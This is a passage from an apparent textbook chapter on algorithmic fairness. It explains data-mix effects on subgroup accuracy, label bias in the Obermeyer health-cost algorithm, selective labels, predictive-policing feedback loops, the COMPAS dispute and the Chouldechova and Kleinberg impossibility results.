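A service that has used all its own village files must get more from somewhere else. According to *The Data Addition Dilemma* (Shen, Raji and Chen, 2024), a larger training set usually improves a model, but records from a different population can teach it patterns that do not hold locally. Rolf and colleagues had already found an example in their skin images. One study supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, and all 7,401 showed harmless lesions. Leaving that study out raised the model's chance of ranking a malignant lesion above a harmless one from 89.0% to 90.5% on images from the other studies.

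In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) examined the problem in intensive care. They used data from 12 American hospitals in the shared eICU database and checked the results on MIMIC-IV, a collection from one Boston hospital, where they used emergency, urgent and planned admissions as separate data sources. For each eICU hospital, they trained a model on 1,000 of its own patients, then added as many as 1,000 from another hospital, either a mixture of patients or only those from one racial group.

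Adding data from more patients in a group did not reliably improve predictions for that group. The researchers found no significant link between the change in accuracy for a group and the change in its share of the data, and the number of added patients did not predict accuracy changes any better. Choosing data from hospitals with similar patients did not reliably help either. At one hospital, adding records from any other source improved accuracy for Black and White patients but nearly always reduced it for patients recorded as "Other".

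Some of this unpredictability may come from small test groups. One of the 12 hospitals had 42 Black patients among 2,529, so a test sample of 400 would contain about seven. In MIMIC-IV, adding emergency patients lowered accuracy for Black patients with urgent admissions by 4.2 points, but the data included only 17 such patients. With so few patients, a test could miss a real benefit.

Tan and colleagues did find one quantity that tracked accuracy, which was the gap between the share of a group for whom the model predicted the outcome and the share who had it. Added sources that narrowed this gap tended to raise accuracy for the minority groups. The link is partly arithmetic, because if 20% of a group die and the model predicts death for 12%, at least 8% of its predictions for that group must be wrong. The rule is also awkward to use, because a developer has to train a model with each candidate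 source and compare its predictions with known outcomes for the group. A developer who can do that could compare the accuracies directly.

The researchers also recalibrated the models, adjusting the scores afterwards so that, for example, about 30% of the people given a 30% risk have the outcome. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, after adding the data source that turned out best or worst for each group.

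| Group | Best source | Best, recalibrated | Worst source | Worst, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +4.2 | +3.4 | −4.1 | −5.9 |
| White | +2.3 | +2.8 | −3.4 | +1.2 |
| Other | +6.1 | +8.7 | −3.4 | −13.0 |

The choice of source mattered more than recalibration. Tan and colleagues recommend combining the two and write that this also improves the worst cases, but their figures support that only for White patients. For the other two groups, recalibration made the worst cases worse.

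### Making the existing files count for more

A developer who cannot get more data can change how much each file counts in training. Importance weighting multiplies the error on each file by γ_g/α_g, the same weight that corrected the average of the 500/500 sample. If villagers are 10% of the population but supply only 10 of 1,000 files, each village file counts ten times and each town file about 0.9 times. This corrects the balance between the groups on average, but a single unusual villager then influences the model as much as 11 townspeople. If villagers already supply 100 of the files, every weight is 1 and weighting changes nothing, so a developer who wants to favour them has to give their files larger weights.

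Worst-group training, or group distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the error of whichever group currently has the highest error, whereas ordinary training minimises the average error over all files. A small group can therefore dominate training for as long as its error is the highest. If that error comes from noise, giving the group more weight cannot help it and may make predictions worse for everyone else.

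In the experiments by Rolf and colleagues, both methods helped most when one group had almost no files, and helped less as the mix improved. Worst-group training reduced group errors more than weighting did on the two image datasets. Weighting had little effect on the census and online-course records, and it increased the error on the book reviews. Neither method helped as much as starting with a good mix. They can make up for part of a shortage, but counting the same people more than once adds no new information about their group.

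### Is bias "a data problem"?

These results are relevant to a long-running argument among AI researchers. In a 2021 essay, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that researchers should move beyond the idea that "algorithmic bias is a data problem". In her view, a model's design also affects whom it harms, and changing the design can be less burdensome than collecting comprehensive data.

Chen and colleagues would start by improving the data. Methods that force a model to treat groups equally often make some predictions worse, and a few randomise them. Chen and colleagues consider this ethically unjustifiable when the prediction is a patient's severity score. Better data can improve both accuracy and fairness. In experiments by Rolf and colleagues, the mix of files affected performance more consistently than weighting did, which also supports focusing on the data.

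But the split into bias, variance and noise supports Hooker too. An unsuitable type of model causes errors that no amount of data will remove. Variance depends on both the data and the model, because a flexible model needs more files than a simple one to give stable results. Rolf and colleagues point out that their own formula may lead developers to collect a great deal of minority data when the right remedy would be a better model. This can happen if the developers have tailored their model to the majority.

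Collecting data can also harm the people it describes. Rolf and colleagues warn that targeted collection can subject a group to extra surveillance or bypass its consent. Extra files also don't correct biased labels, such as the job ratings in Suresh and Guttag's example. It is fair to call a gap "a data problem" when it is caused mainly by variance, as it was in the book reviews that Chen and colleagues studied. They estimated that more reviews for the less represented gender of author could close that gap completely. For other gaps, the phrase can lead a developer to collect thousands of files that will not help.

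### Delay, deploy for all, or deploy for some

Sometimes nobody can fix the training data soon. Vandersluis and Savulescu (2024), in *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare*, consider what to do with a tool that works well for most patients but badly for a few. Developers can delay it until it works for everyone, release it for everyone now, or release it only for the groups it works well for.

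Vandersluis and Savulescu first consider a Cambridge tool that helps compare breast cancer treatments. Its makers trained it on data from almost a million women and offered it only to women. About one man has the disease for every 100 women who do, and differences in hormones and symptoms make it risky to apply women's results to men. Vandersluis and Savulescu defend the restriction because waiting for enough male patients would have denied women an urgent benefit without helping any man, and including men straight away might have given them bad advice.

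The second case, Google's DermAssist app, is harder. The app identifies skin conditions, including melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Of the 16,530 examples in the underlying model's training data, 46 were of the darkest skin type. Melanoma is about 30 times rarer in people with dark skin, but poor access to healthcare and past abuses in medical research may have made the shortage of examples worse. Nobody has published figures on how well the app works in practice, so Vandersluis and Savulescu consider two possibilities. If the app sends many dark-skinned patients to a specialist unnecessarily but still helps them overall, they argue that Google should offer it to everyone and state its accuracy for each group. If it does them more harm than good, they see a strong case for offering it only to light-skinned patients while Google urgently gathers more data. They say the excluded patients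 should get easier access to human doctors and an honest explanation.

One objection is that people who are already better off would benefit first. Vandersluis and Savulescu reply that withholding the app from everyone would let light-skinned patients die without saving anyone else. They draw on the philosopher Derek Parfit's view that benefits to the worse off deserve extra, but not unlimited, weight. Their reply is strongest when the missing data can't be obtained, and they acknowledge that a company as rich as Google could probably have collected more.

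Vandersluis and Savulescu take the effect of selective release on incentives more seriously. If a company may sell a version for the majority and promise to cover other groups later, it has less reason to include minorities from the start, and very small groups may never be included. Vandersluis and Savulescu want regulators to demand a scientific reason for each exclusion and to enforce a timetable for ending it. The case for selective release depends heavily on regulators doing this, and it is uncertain whether they would.

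Deciding who belongs to an excluded group is also difficult in practice. Skin tone is a continuum, and a model may fail for a combination of characteristics that nobody has thought to check. Software can flag unfamiliar cases, but it is often unreliable. If developers cannot identify the patients at risk, Vandersluis and Savulescu would delay the model's release for everyone.

Their defence of the breast cancer tool relies on the excluded patients being no worse off, which is plausible for a tool that advises on one patient at a time but may not hold when people compete for places. If the care service used its model only for townspeople and left villagers to a nurse's judgement, somebody would still have to decide how to divide the 100 places between the two groups. A villager could lose a place because of that decision without being scored by the model.

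## What goes wrong when the records themselves are skewed?

Suppose the care service obtains a file on every person in the area, so its training data match the population exactly. The developers then choose next year's medical costs as the label, because sick people cost more to treat and every hospital records its costs.

Two people in the data are 78 and have equally severe heart failure, diabetes and kidney disease. One lives near the hospital and sees a specialist every few months, and care for this patient costs $10,000 a year. The other lives in a village with two buses a day and misses half his appointments, and his care costs $8,000. A model that predicts costs perfectly will rank the first patient higher, and if the cut-off for home support is $9,000, only the first patient will get it.

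If costs rise in proportion to illness, and villagers cost 20% less than equally ill townspeople, a villager has to be 25% sicker to get the same score (1/0.8 = 1.25). Adding more village files would only help the model estimate the 20% difference more precisely, and testing the model against recorded costs would show no error. This is label bias, a gap between the label (here, cost) and the target (illness) that differs from group to group.

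### A score that predicted costs

Many American health systems run care management programmes, which give patients with complex needs more appointments and extra attention from nurses. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial scores to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such scores are applied to roughly 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of the most widely used in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. They did not name its maker, but Wyden (2024), a US senator, identified it as Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group.

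The researchers had the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for consideration by the programme. The hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling patients above the 55th. The model used the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. It was trained to predict total medical spending in the following year.

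Several common checks would have found nothing wrong. Black patients made up 12% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the automatic cut-off, and their average score was slightly higher than that of White patients. The cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

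The researchers found the problem by comparing the health of patients with equal scores. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, blood sugar, kidney function and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

Care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients had less surgery and specialist care, but more emergency care and dialysis. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so the researchers considered other explanations, such as transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and how doctors treat Black patients. The researchers cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or White doctors. Patients who saw a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended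 preventive care.

The study's best-known result comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. Black patients' share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. But the swaps were based on illnesses recorded during the year the score was meant to predict, which a real service could not know in advance.

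A second experiment is a better guide to what a service could achieve. The researchers trained three new models that differed only in the label they predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest. "Avoidable" costs are the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among those selected |
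|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from costs to illness nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. It also meant the selected patients accounted for less of the total spending, which matters to a manager who mainly wants to save money. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting costs was a reasonable choice, since saving money was one of the programme's aims.

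Doctors made the final enrolment decisions but corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random at each level of the score, at the doctors' actual enrolment rates, would have given 18.3%. Picking those with the most predicted illness at each level would have given 26.9%.

### After the 2019 study

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. Working with the researchers, it tried a label that combined health with costs, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. This test used past data and did not measure what happened in clinics afterwards. Obermeyer (2024), in *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, told the US Senate that many of the biased algorithms "remain in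 use today". He added that poorer, rural and less-educated patients face the same problem, because they too get less care than they need.

Obermeyer and his colleagues have since helped other organisations check their algorithms. Chicago Booth's *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021), which came out of this work, describes labels that miss the intended target as "far more common" than unrepresentative training data. This claim reflects the team's experience with those organisations, not a survey of the industry. According to Medical Device Network, the team also found that an emergency triage index used in about 80% of US hospitals performed poorly for Black patients. Obermeyer discussed the subject again in *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (2026), a podcast interview from KFF, a health policy organisation. According to KFF's summary, the discussion stressed that the context of the data determines whether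 an AI system is useful and fair, however precise its analysis.

A label based on illness can be skewed too. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* points out that recorded diagnoses depend partly on doctors' judgement and the resources available to them. A person who rarely sees a doctor may have several undiagnosed illnesses. If undiagnosed illness was more common among the Black patients in the 2019 study, the true difference in health at equal scores was larger than the recorded one.

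### When an extra feature makes the ranking worse

Developers often give a model every feature they have, expecting the training program to filter out the useless ones. This usually works when the label is sound, but Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) prove in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that extra features can make the model worse at predicting the target when the label is biased.

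Suppose the care service goes back to using emergency admissions as its label. Two patients each had two admissions last year, but one lives beside the hospital and the other lives in a village 20 miles away. Villagers often get through a crisis at home, so the distant patient probably had more crises. That patient is therefore at greater risk of harm next year but less likely to be admitted. If the developers add distance as a feature, the model will correctly predict fewer admissions for the distant patient and move that patient down the list, despite the greater risk of harm.

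The general condition is that developers should leave out a feature if, among people who are alike in all the other features, it is linked to the label in one direction and to the target in the other. The reason is a formula for how adding the feature changes the model's average squared error in predicting the target:

change in error = V − 2C

V is how much the model's predictions vary because of the new feature, among people who are otherwise alike. C is the covariance between those predictions and the target among the same people, which is positive if people with higher predictions tend to have more of the target. V cannot be negative, so the error rises whenever the new feature changes the predictions and C is zero or negative. In a linear model, C is negative if the feature is linked to the label in one direction and to the target in the other. The error falls only if C is more than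 half of V, so a weak link in the right direction is not enough. If the label differs from the target only by random noise, C equals V, and adding the feature reduces the error by V.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues applied this to 25,918 felony cases from an American county. The data included actual rearrests but not who had committed new crimes, so the researchers simulated offending under a range of assumptions. A model that left out neighbourhood predicted offending better than one that included it if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to offend than others of the same age with the same arrest record. The simulation cannot show whether they were less likely to offend in this county.

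There is observational evidence that enforcement is uneven. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite research in Seattle, where Black people who delivered drugs were arrested at a higher rate than white people who did. The researchers used surveys and fieldwork to estimate who was delivering drugs. Another study compared speeding tickets with speeds calculated from mobile phone movements, and found that drivers' chances of a ticket varied by neighbourhood even when speeding was equally common.

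Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used a public version of the 2019 patient data, with artificial values that imitate the originals, to train two models to predict costs. One model used 150 features, and the other used only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past costs and demographic details. However many patients could be selected, the smaller model found more of those who had at least three chronic diseases the following year, and it selected more Black patients. A hospital that can't replace its cost label could therefore still improve its ranking by removing features.

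To apply the condition, developers need to know how a feature relates to the target, but they usually cannot observe the target. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring it for a small sample of people. If that is impossible, developers can simulate the target under various assumptions and check whether the choice of features changes.

### Detecting a bad label

The most direct test for label bias is to compare the needs of people from different groups who have the same score. In his Senate testimony, Obermeyer proposed that public health programmes use independent data to evaluate algorithms this way before paying for them. He also wanted to stop developers from selling a prediction of costs as a prediction of "health needs". *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) notes that an algorithm can pass ordinary fairness tests while predicting the wrong quantity,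 so those tests are no substitute for this comparison.

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) presents AEquity, a method for comparing possible labels before training a full model. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each record into a few numbers and then reconstructs the record from them. The researchers train it on larger and larger samples of patients who share a group and a label, such as Black patients with high costs. They track how the reconstruction error changes as the sample grows, and use this to estimate how many records the network needs to learn the patterns in these patients' data. They then repeat this for patients in the other group with the same label. A large difference between the two estimates suggests that the label picks out different kinds of patients in each group.

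The researchers tested AEquity on health insurance data from 1,024 patients, half of them Black and half White, who made up 3% of the available records. Among patients with high total costs, the groups differed by 0.47 on the method's logarithmic scale, meaning one group needed about 1.4 times as many records as the other. When the label was chronic conditions, the difference was not statistically distinguishable from zero. AEquity therefore favoured chronic conditions as the label, as the 2019 study had, but used far fewer patients.

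But this was an easy test, because the researchers already knew which label was biased. In ordinary use, a value for one group is meaningful only when compared with another group's value for the same outcome. To use the method, the analyst has to know which group each patient belongs to, and can choose only among recorded labels. A difference may arise because one group is more varied, in which case the remedy is more data from that group, not a new label. And a small difference does not prove that a label measures need, since the label could be equally poor for both groups.

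### Outcomes that nobody recorded

Sometimes a record has no outcome to use as a label because an earlier decision prevented it. A court finds out whether a defendant commits a crime before trial only if a judge releases the defendant. An employer finds out how well applicants perform only if it hires them. Researchers use the term "selective labels" for outcomes recorded only for people whom an earlier decision selected.

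In the invented example below, all 2,000 defendants have identical files and the two groups are equally likely to reoffend. Judges are stricter with group B. In both groups, judges notice some signs of danger in the courtroom that are not in the files.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would reoffend if released | 300 (30%) | 300 (30%) |
| Released | 800 | 500 |
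| Reoffended after release | 200 (25%) | 75 (15%) |
| Detained | 200 | 500 |
| Would have reoffended if released instead | 100 (50%) | 225 (45%) |

A model trained on the released defendants, with group as a feature, will predict a risk of 25% for group A and 15% for group B. If the developers test it on other released defendants, the predictions will be correct. But if the court uses it for all defendants, the model will underestimate the risk by five percentage points in group A and by 15 in group B. Group B looks safer in the records because the judges released only its least dangerous members. If the judges had chosen at random whom to detain, the rate among released defendants would have been the true 30% in both groups.

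A welfare office has the same problem if it investigates only the households that its staff suspect. Developers can make this worse by recording every uninvestigated household as honest. The missing outcomes then become wrong labels, and the model learns whom the staff used to suspect. One remedy is to also investigate a small random sample of households.

Courts can hardly release defendants at random, so their analysts have to rely on statistical corrections, such as the weighting that Allegheny used for its housing score. These corrections work only if the records contain the facts that influenced the original decisions. They would fail in the court example, where judges relied on what they saw in the courtroom.

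### Patrols that create their own records

In policing, predictions can also influence which crimes police record later. PredPol, a program that Los Angeles and other American cities have used, treats crimes like earthquakes with aftershocks, so each recorded crime temporarily raises the predicted risk in its area. Police then patrol where the predicted risk is highest, find crimes there and add them to the data.

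In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated this process for drug crime in Oakland, California. They combined real police records with an artificial population of likely drug users based on public health data. As Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) recount in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, the predictions moved far from the estimated pattern of drug crime once the simulated police added what they discovered on patrol to the records. The program kept sending them back to the same neighbourhoods. These were mostly neighbourhoods with minority or low-income residents, according to Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*.

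Ensign and colleagues explain the loop with a mathematical model of one officer and two areas, A and B. Each day the officer chooses an area at random, with chances proportional to each area's recorded crimes, and records any crime discovered there. The table shows one possible sequence in which both areas have the same crime rate. It omits days without a discovery because they don't change the chances.

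| Round | Crime discovered in | Records in A / B | Chance of visiting A next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1 / 1 | 50% |
| 1 | A | 2 / 1 | 67% |
| 2 | A | 3 / 1 | 75% |
| 3 | B | 3 / 2 | 60% |
| 4 | A | 4 / 2 | 67% |

The chance of visiting A eventually settles, but not necessarily at the correct value of 50%. If each area starts with one record, it is equally likely to settle at any value between 0% and 100%. If earlier patrols had left 30 records in A and 10 in B, it would probably settle near 75%, and the old imbalance would persist even though the areas have equal crime.

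If officers find a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, patrols proportional to crime would spend 52% of their time in B, but in the model, B's share of patrols approaches 100%. When B has half of the records, the probability that the next discovery comes from B is 0.11/(0.11 + 0.10), or 52.4%. When B has 60%, the probability is 62.3%. The probability is always a little higher than B's current share, so the share tends to keep rising.

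With rates this close, though, B's share rises extremely slowly. If the two areas started with equal shares, the total number of records would have to grow to about 17 billion times its starting size before this effect alone raised B's share to 90%. The loop is much faster if the police always visit the area with the most records. In the two-area example, the officer would then go every day to the area where the first crime was discovered.

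Crimes that residents report weaken the feedback loop, because they enter the record regardless of where officers patrol. Suppose the crime rates are 10% in area A and 20% in area B, so B should get 67% of patrols. If the record includes only crimes that police discover, B's share approaches 100%. If reported and discovered crimes have equal weight, B's share is 73% under the formula Ensign and colleagues derive. They also show that police could prevent the runaway effect by adjusting the data on discovered crimes before entering it, without changing the prediction software.

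Crime reports are also biased, since victims in some areas are less likely to call the police. Officers don't record every complaint either. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) cites research in Kensington, where police tended to accept complaints from middle-class residents and reject those from white working-class residents. People in racially mixed communities were less willing to report crimes.

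Nil-Jana Akpinar and colleagues studied the effect of unequal crime reporting in Bogotá, Colombia. According to Semsar and colleagues, Akpinar's team simulated crimes to match each district's rate of victimisation, then deleted some based on how often victims there go to the police. Two prediction models both identified too few hotspots in districts with low reporting. The simulation included no patrols, so this bias came from the reports alone, without a feedback loop.

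Police can have the same problems without prediction software. Semsar and colleagues used real crime records from Baltimore to simulate 300 days of predictive policing and of hot spots policing, an older method that sends officers to areas with many past crimes. Both methods developed feedback loops. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate on average over the 300 days, but its bias grew faster, so it might do worse over a longer period. In some simulations, the extra patrols went to White neighbourhoods, the opposite of the pattern in Oakland.

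All these results on feedback come from simulations or mathematics. The best-known field evidence is a randomised trial that P. Jeffrey Brantingham and colleagues published in 2018. On some days an algorithm chose 20 hotspots for police to patrol, and on others human analysts chose them. The racial makeup of arrests did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day. This suggests the algorithm was no more biased than the analysts in the short term, but both could have shared a bias from the same records. The trial did not measure whether patrols became more concentrated over the years, as the simulations predict.

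## Which definitions of fairness apply to a score, and can they all hold?

Two people can accept the same records and still disagree about whether a score is fair. The best-known dispute concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. Defendants answer questions about earlier arrests, housing, drug use and other matters, but not race. The software then scores their risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their arrests over the next two years. The table uses the counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which treats any score above 4 as a prediction of reoffending.

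| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk rating, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher-risk rating, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Low-risk rating, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Low-risk rating, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica called COMPAS biased against Black defendants because those who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to have a higher-risk rating. Northpointe, which made the tool, replied that a higher-risk rating was correct about equally often for both groups. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), Chouldechova describes an analysis by the criminologist Anthony Flores and colleagues, which also found that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended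 at about the same rate.

Both sides had calculated correctly. The 805 Black defendants who were rated higher risk but had no new arrest made up 37% of all Black defendants rated higher risk, and 45% of all Black defendants with no new arrest. For white defendants, the corresponding figures were 41% and 23%. ProPublica replied that Northpointe was judging the tool from the perspective of its customers, mainly judges. A judge wants to know how far to trust a rating, while a defendant who will not reoffend wants to know the chance of being rated higher risk anyway.

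*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had mistakenly kept too many reoffenders in its data, which raised the overall two-year rate of reoffending from 36.2% to 45.1%. This affects the predictive values but hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates, because each is a share of people who had the same outcome. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds.

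### The criteria in words and symbols

In the next table, A is a person's group and S is the score. Y = 1 means the person has the outcome, and D = 1 means the system selects the person, whether for a care place or detention. P is the share of people.

| Criterion | Requirement | Moral idea |
|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | P(D = 1 given A) is the same for every group | Groups should share benefits and burdens in proportion to their size |
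| Error-rate balance | P(D = 1 given Y = 0 and A) and P(D = 0 given Y = 1 and A) are the same for every group | People who turn out alike should run the same risk of a mistake |
| Equal opportunity | P(D = 0 given Y = 1 and A) is the same for every group | People who ought to be selected should have the same chance in every group |
| Predictive parity | P(Y = 1 given D = 1 and A) is the same for every group | Selection should be equally good evidence about anyone |
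| Calibration within groups | P(Y = 1 given S = s and A) = s for every score and group | A score should mean the same for everyone |

Calibration sometimes requires developers to use group membership, such as gender, as a feature. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) report in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that women in Broward County with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5. A judge who treats equal scores as equal risk will therefore be too harsh on women. Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women for this reason.

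Two further criteria compare individuals. In 2012 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed that a system should treat similar people similarly. For a yes/no decision, the chances of selection for any two people x and x′ must satisfy

|P(D = 1 for x) − P(D = 1 for x′)| ≤ d(x, x′)

where d measures how much the two people differ in ways that matter for the decision. If two patients differ by 0.05, their chances of a care place can differ by at most five percentage points. A sharp cut-off breaks this rule, since the patients ranked 100th and 101st may be almost identical and yet have chances of 100% and 0%. The rule also needs somebody to define d. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that Dwork's team did not say how to measure similarity, and most disputes about fairness are partly disputes about which differences matter.

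Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed counterfactual fairness in 2017. A prediction is fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group:

P(Ŷ(a) = y given X = x and A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y given X = x and A = a)

Here X is what the file records, and Ŷ(a′) is the prediction that the same person would have received as a member of group a′. Under this definition, nobody should do worse because of their group. To test this, the analyst has to model everything that living in a village causes, not just change "village" to "town" in the file. A villager who had lived in town would also have been closer to the hospital and might have had more admissions.

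Some causal definitions of fairness may be impossible to apply to race. In *Designing equitable algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) doubt that anyone can say precisely what it would mean for a person's race to have been different. They also cite a proof that one prominent causal definition often permits only a system that makes the same decision about everybody.

### Why COMPAS could not satisfy both sides

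Chouldechova showed that the clash in Broward County follows from arithmetic. Take a group of N people with base rate p, so that pN people have the outcome. A tool with false negative rate FNR flags the rest of them:

true positives = pN × (1 − FNR)

If the positive predictive value is PPV, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for every true positive. With a PPV of 60%, that is two false positives for every three true ones. So

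false positives = pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

Dividing by the (1 − p)N people who do not have the outcome gives the false positive rate:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. The next table shows this for 1,000 people in each group, with a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 40% in both.

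| | Base rate 30% | Base rate 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Have the outcome | 300 | 500 |
| True positives | 180 | 300 |
| False positives | 120 | 200 |
| Do not have the outcome | 700 | 500 |
| False positive rate | 17% | 40% |

The group with the higher base rate has more false positives and fewer people without the outcome, so its false positive rate is higher. A developer could lower that rate to 17% by reducing the number of people wrongly flagged from 200 to 86. But then 78% of the flagged people in that group would have the outcome, compared with 60% in the other, so a flag would no longer indicate the same likelihood of the outcome in both groups.

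The two groups still could not have equal selection rates. With a false positive rate of 17% and a false negative rate of 40% in both groups, the tool would flag 30% of one group and 39% of the other. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) examines this second conflict, which also disappears when base rates are equal.

### The theorem for scores

Chouldechova's formula applies to yes/no predictions. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for the scores themselves. It considers three conditions: the score is calibrated within each group, people who have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups, and so do people who do not have it. The paper proves that a score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base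 rates.

The reason takes a few lines. If a score is calibrated in a group, the average score in that group equals its base rate p. Let y be the average score of the people who have the outcome and x the average score of those who do not. Then

py + (1 − p)x = p, which means x = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − y)

If people with the outcome have an average score of 60% in both groups, and the base rates are 30% and 50%, then people without the outcome must average 17% in the first group and 40% in the second. When the base rate p differs, the same values of x and y solve the equation for both groups only if y = 1 and x = 0, meaning that everyone with the outcome scores 100% and everyone else scores 0%.

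When groups have equal base rates, a developer can satisfy all three conditions by giving every person the base rate as their score. That score is useless for ranking, though, and a more informative one may still fail the conditions. The theorem applies however the scores are made, so it also covers risk estimates by a nurse or judge.

Calibrated scores can still lead to decisions with equal error rates, because a score and the decision based on it are different things. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes a result by Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar, who worked out when this is possible. It usually requires a separate cut-off for each group. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with a calibrated score and base rates of 50% and 30%. At every shared cut-off, the group with the higher base rate has more false positives and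 fewer false negatives. Lowering the cut-off to 30% for the group with the lower base rate raises its false positive rate to 26.9%, which matches the other group's. People with the same estimated risk can then get different decisions depending on their group.

### Error rates depend on who else is in the group

Corbett-Davies and Goel think the impossibility results matter less than they seem to, because error rates are a poor measure of fairness. A group's false positive rate depends on how risk is distributed among its members. If the police in Broward County had arrested another 1,000 Black residents who then got low scores and were not arrested again, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have fallen from 45% to 29%. No one already in the data would have had a different score, and 1,000 more low-risk people would have been booked into jail.

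Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible and applying one cut-off to everyone, based on the costs and benefits of the decision. If preventing a crime is worth twice the cost of detaining a person, a court should detain defendants whose risk is at least 50%. Error rates will usually differ between groups under this rule, but two people with the same risk get the same treatment.

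This is persuasive only if the estimates are good, which calibration does not guarantee. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of a bank that wants to refuse loans to a minority, so it bases its scores on neighbourhood alone and ignores income and credit history. If 20% of borrowers in a neighbourhood default, everyone there gets a score of 20%, including people whose own records would put them at 5%. The scores can be perfectly calibrated for every racial group while the bank turns away reliable borrowers.

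Using a single cut-off also assumes that mistakes harm everyone equally. The philosopher Robert Long argues that a wrongful refusal or detention can do more damage to people who are already disadvantaged, and that when it does, the cut-off should differ between groups. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that unequal harm could justify different cut-offs. Seth Lazar and Jake Stone, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, hold that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and the developers could improve it without making predictions unreasonably worse for others. On their view, a gap in accuracy is a reason to look for better features or more data before changing the cut-off.

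Comparing error rates between groups is more informative when there is no reason to expect the task to be harder for one group. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues accept this comparison as a test of speech recognition and face analysis, such as the products that mislabelled darker-skinned women. The distribution of risk for a disease or a crime often differs between groups, so a gap in error rates alone does not show whether anything is wrong.

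### People, coins and rooms

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, goes further, arguing that almost none of the group criteria is necessary for fairness. He imagines that each person receives a random weighted coin, labeled with its true chance of landing heads. The people are then randomly assigned to two rooms. A predictor reads each label, uses it as the score, and predicts heads if it is above 50%. The table shows one possible outcome, in which the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels suggest.

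| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| People and their coins | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| Heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predicted heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |

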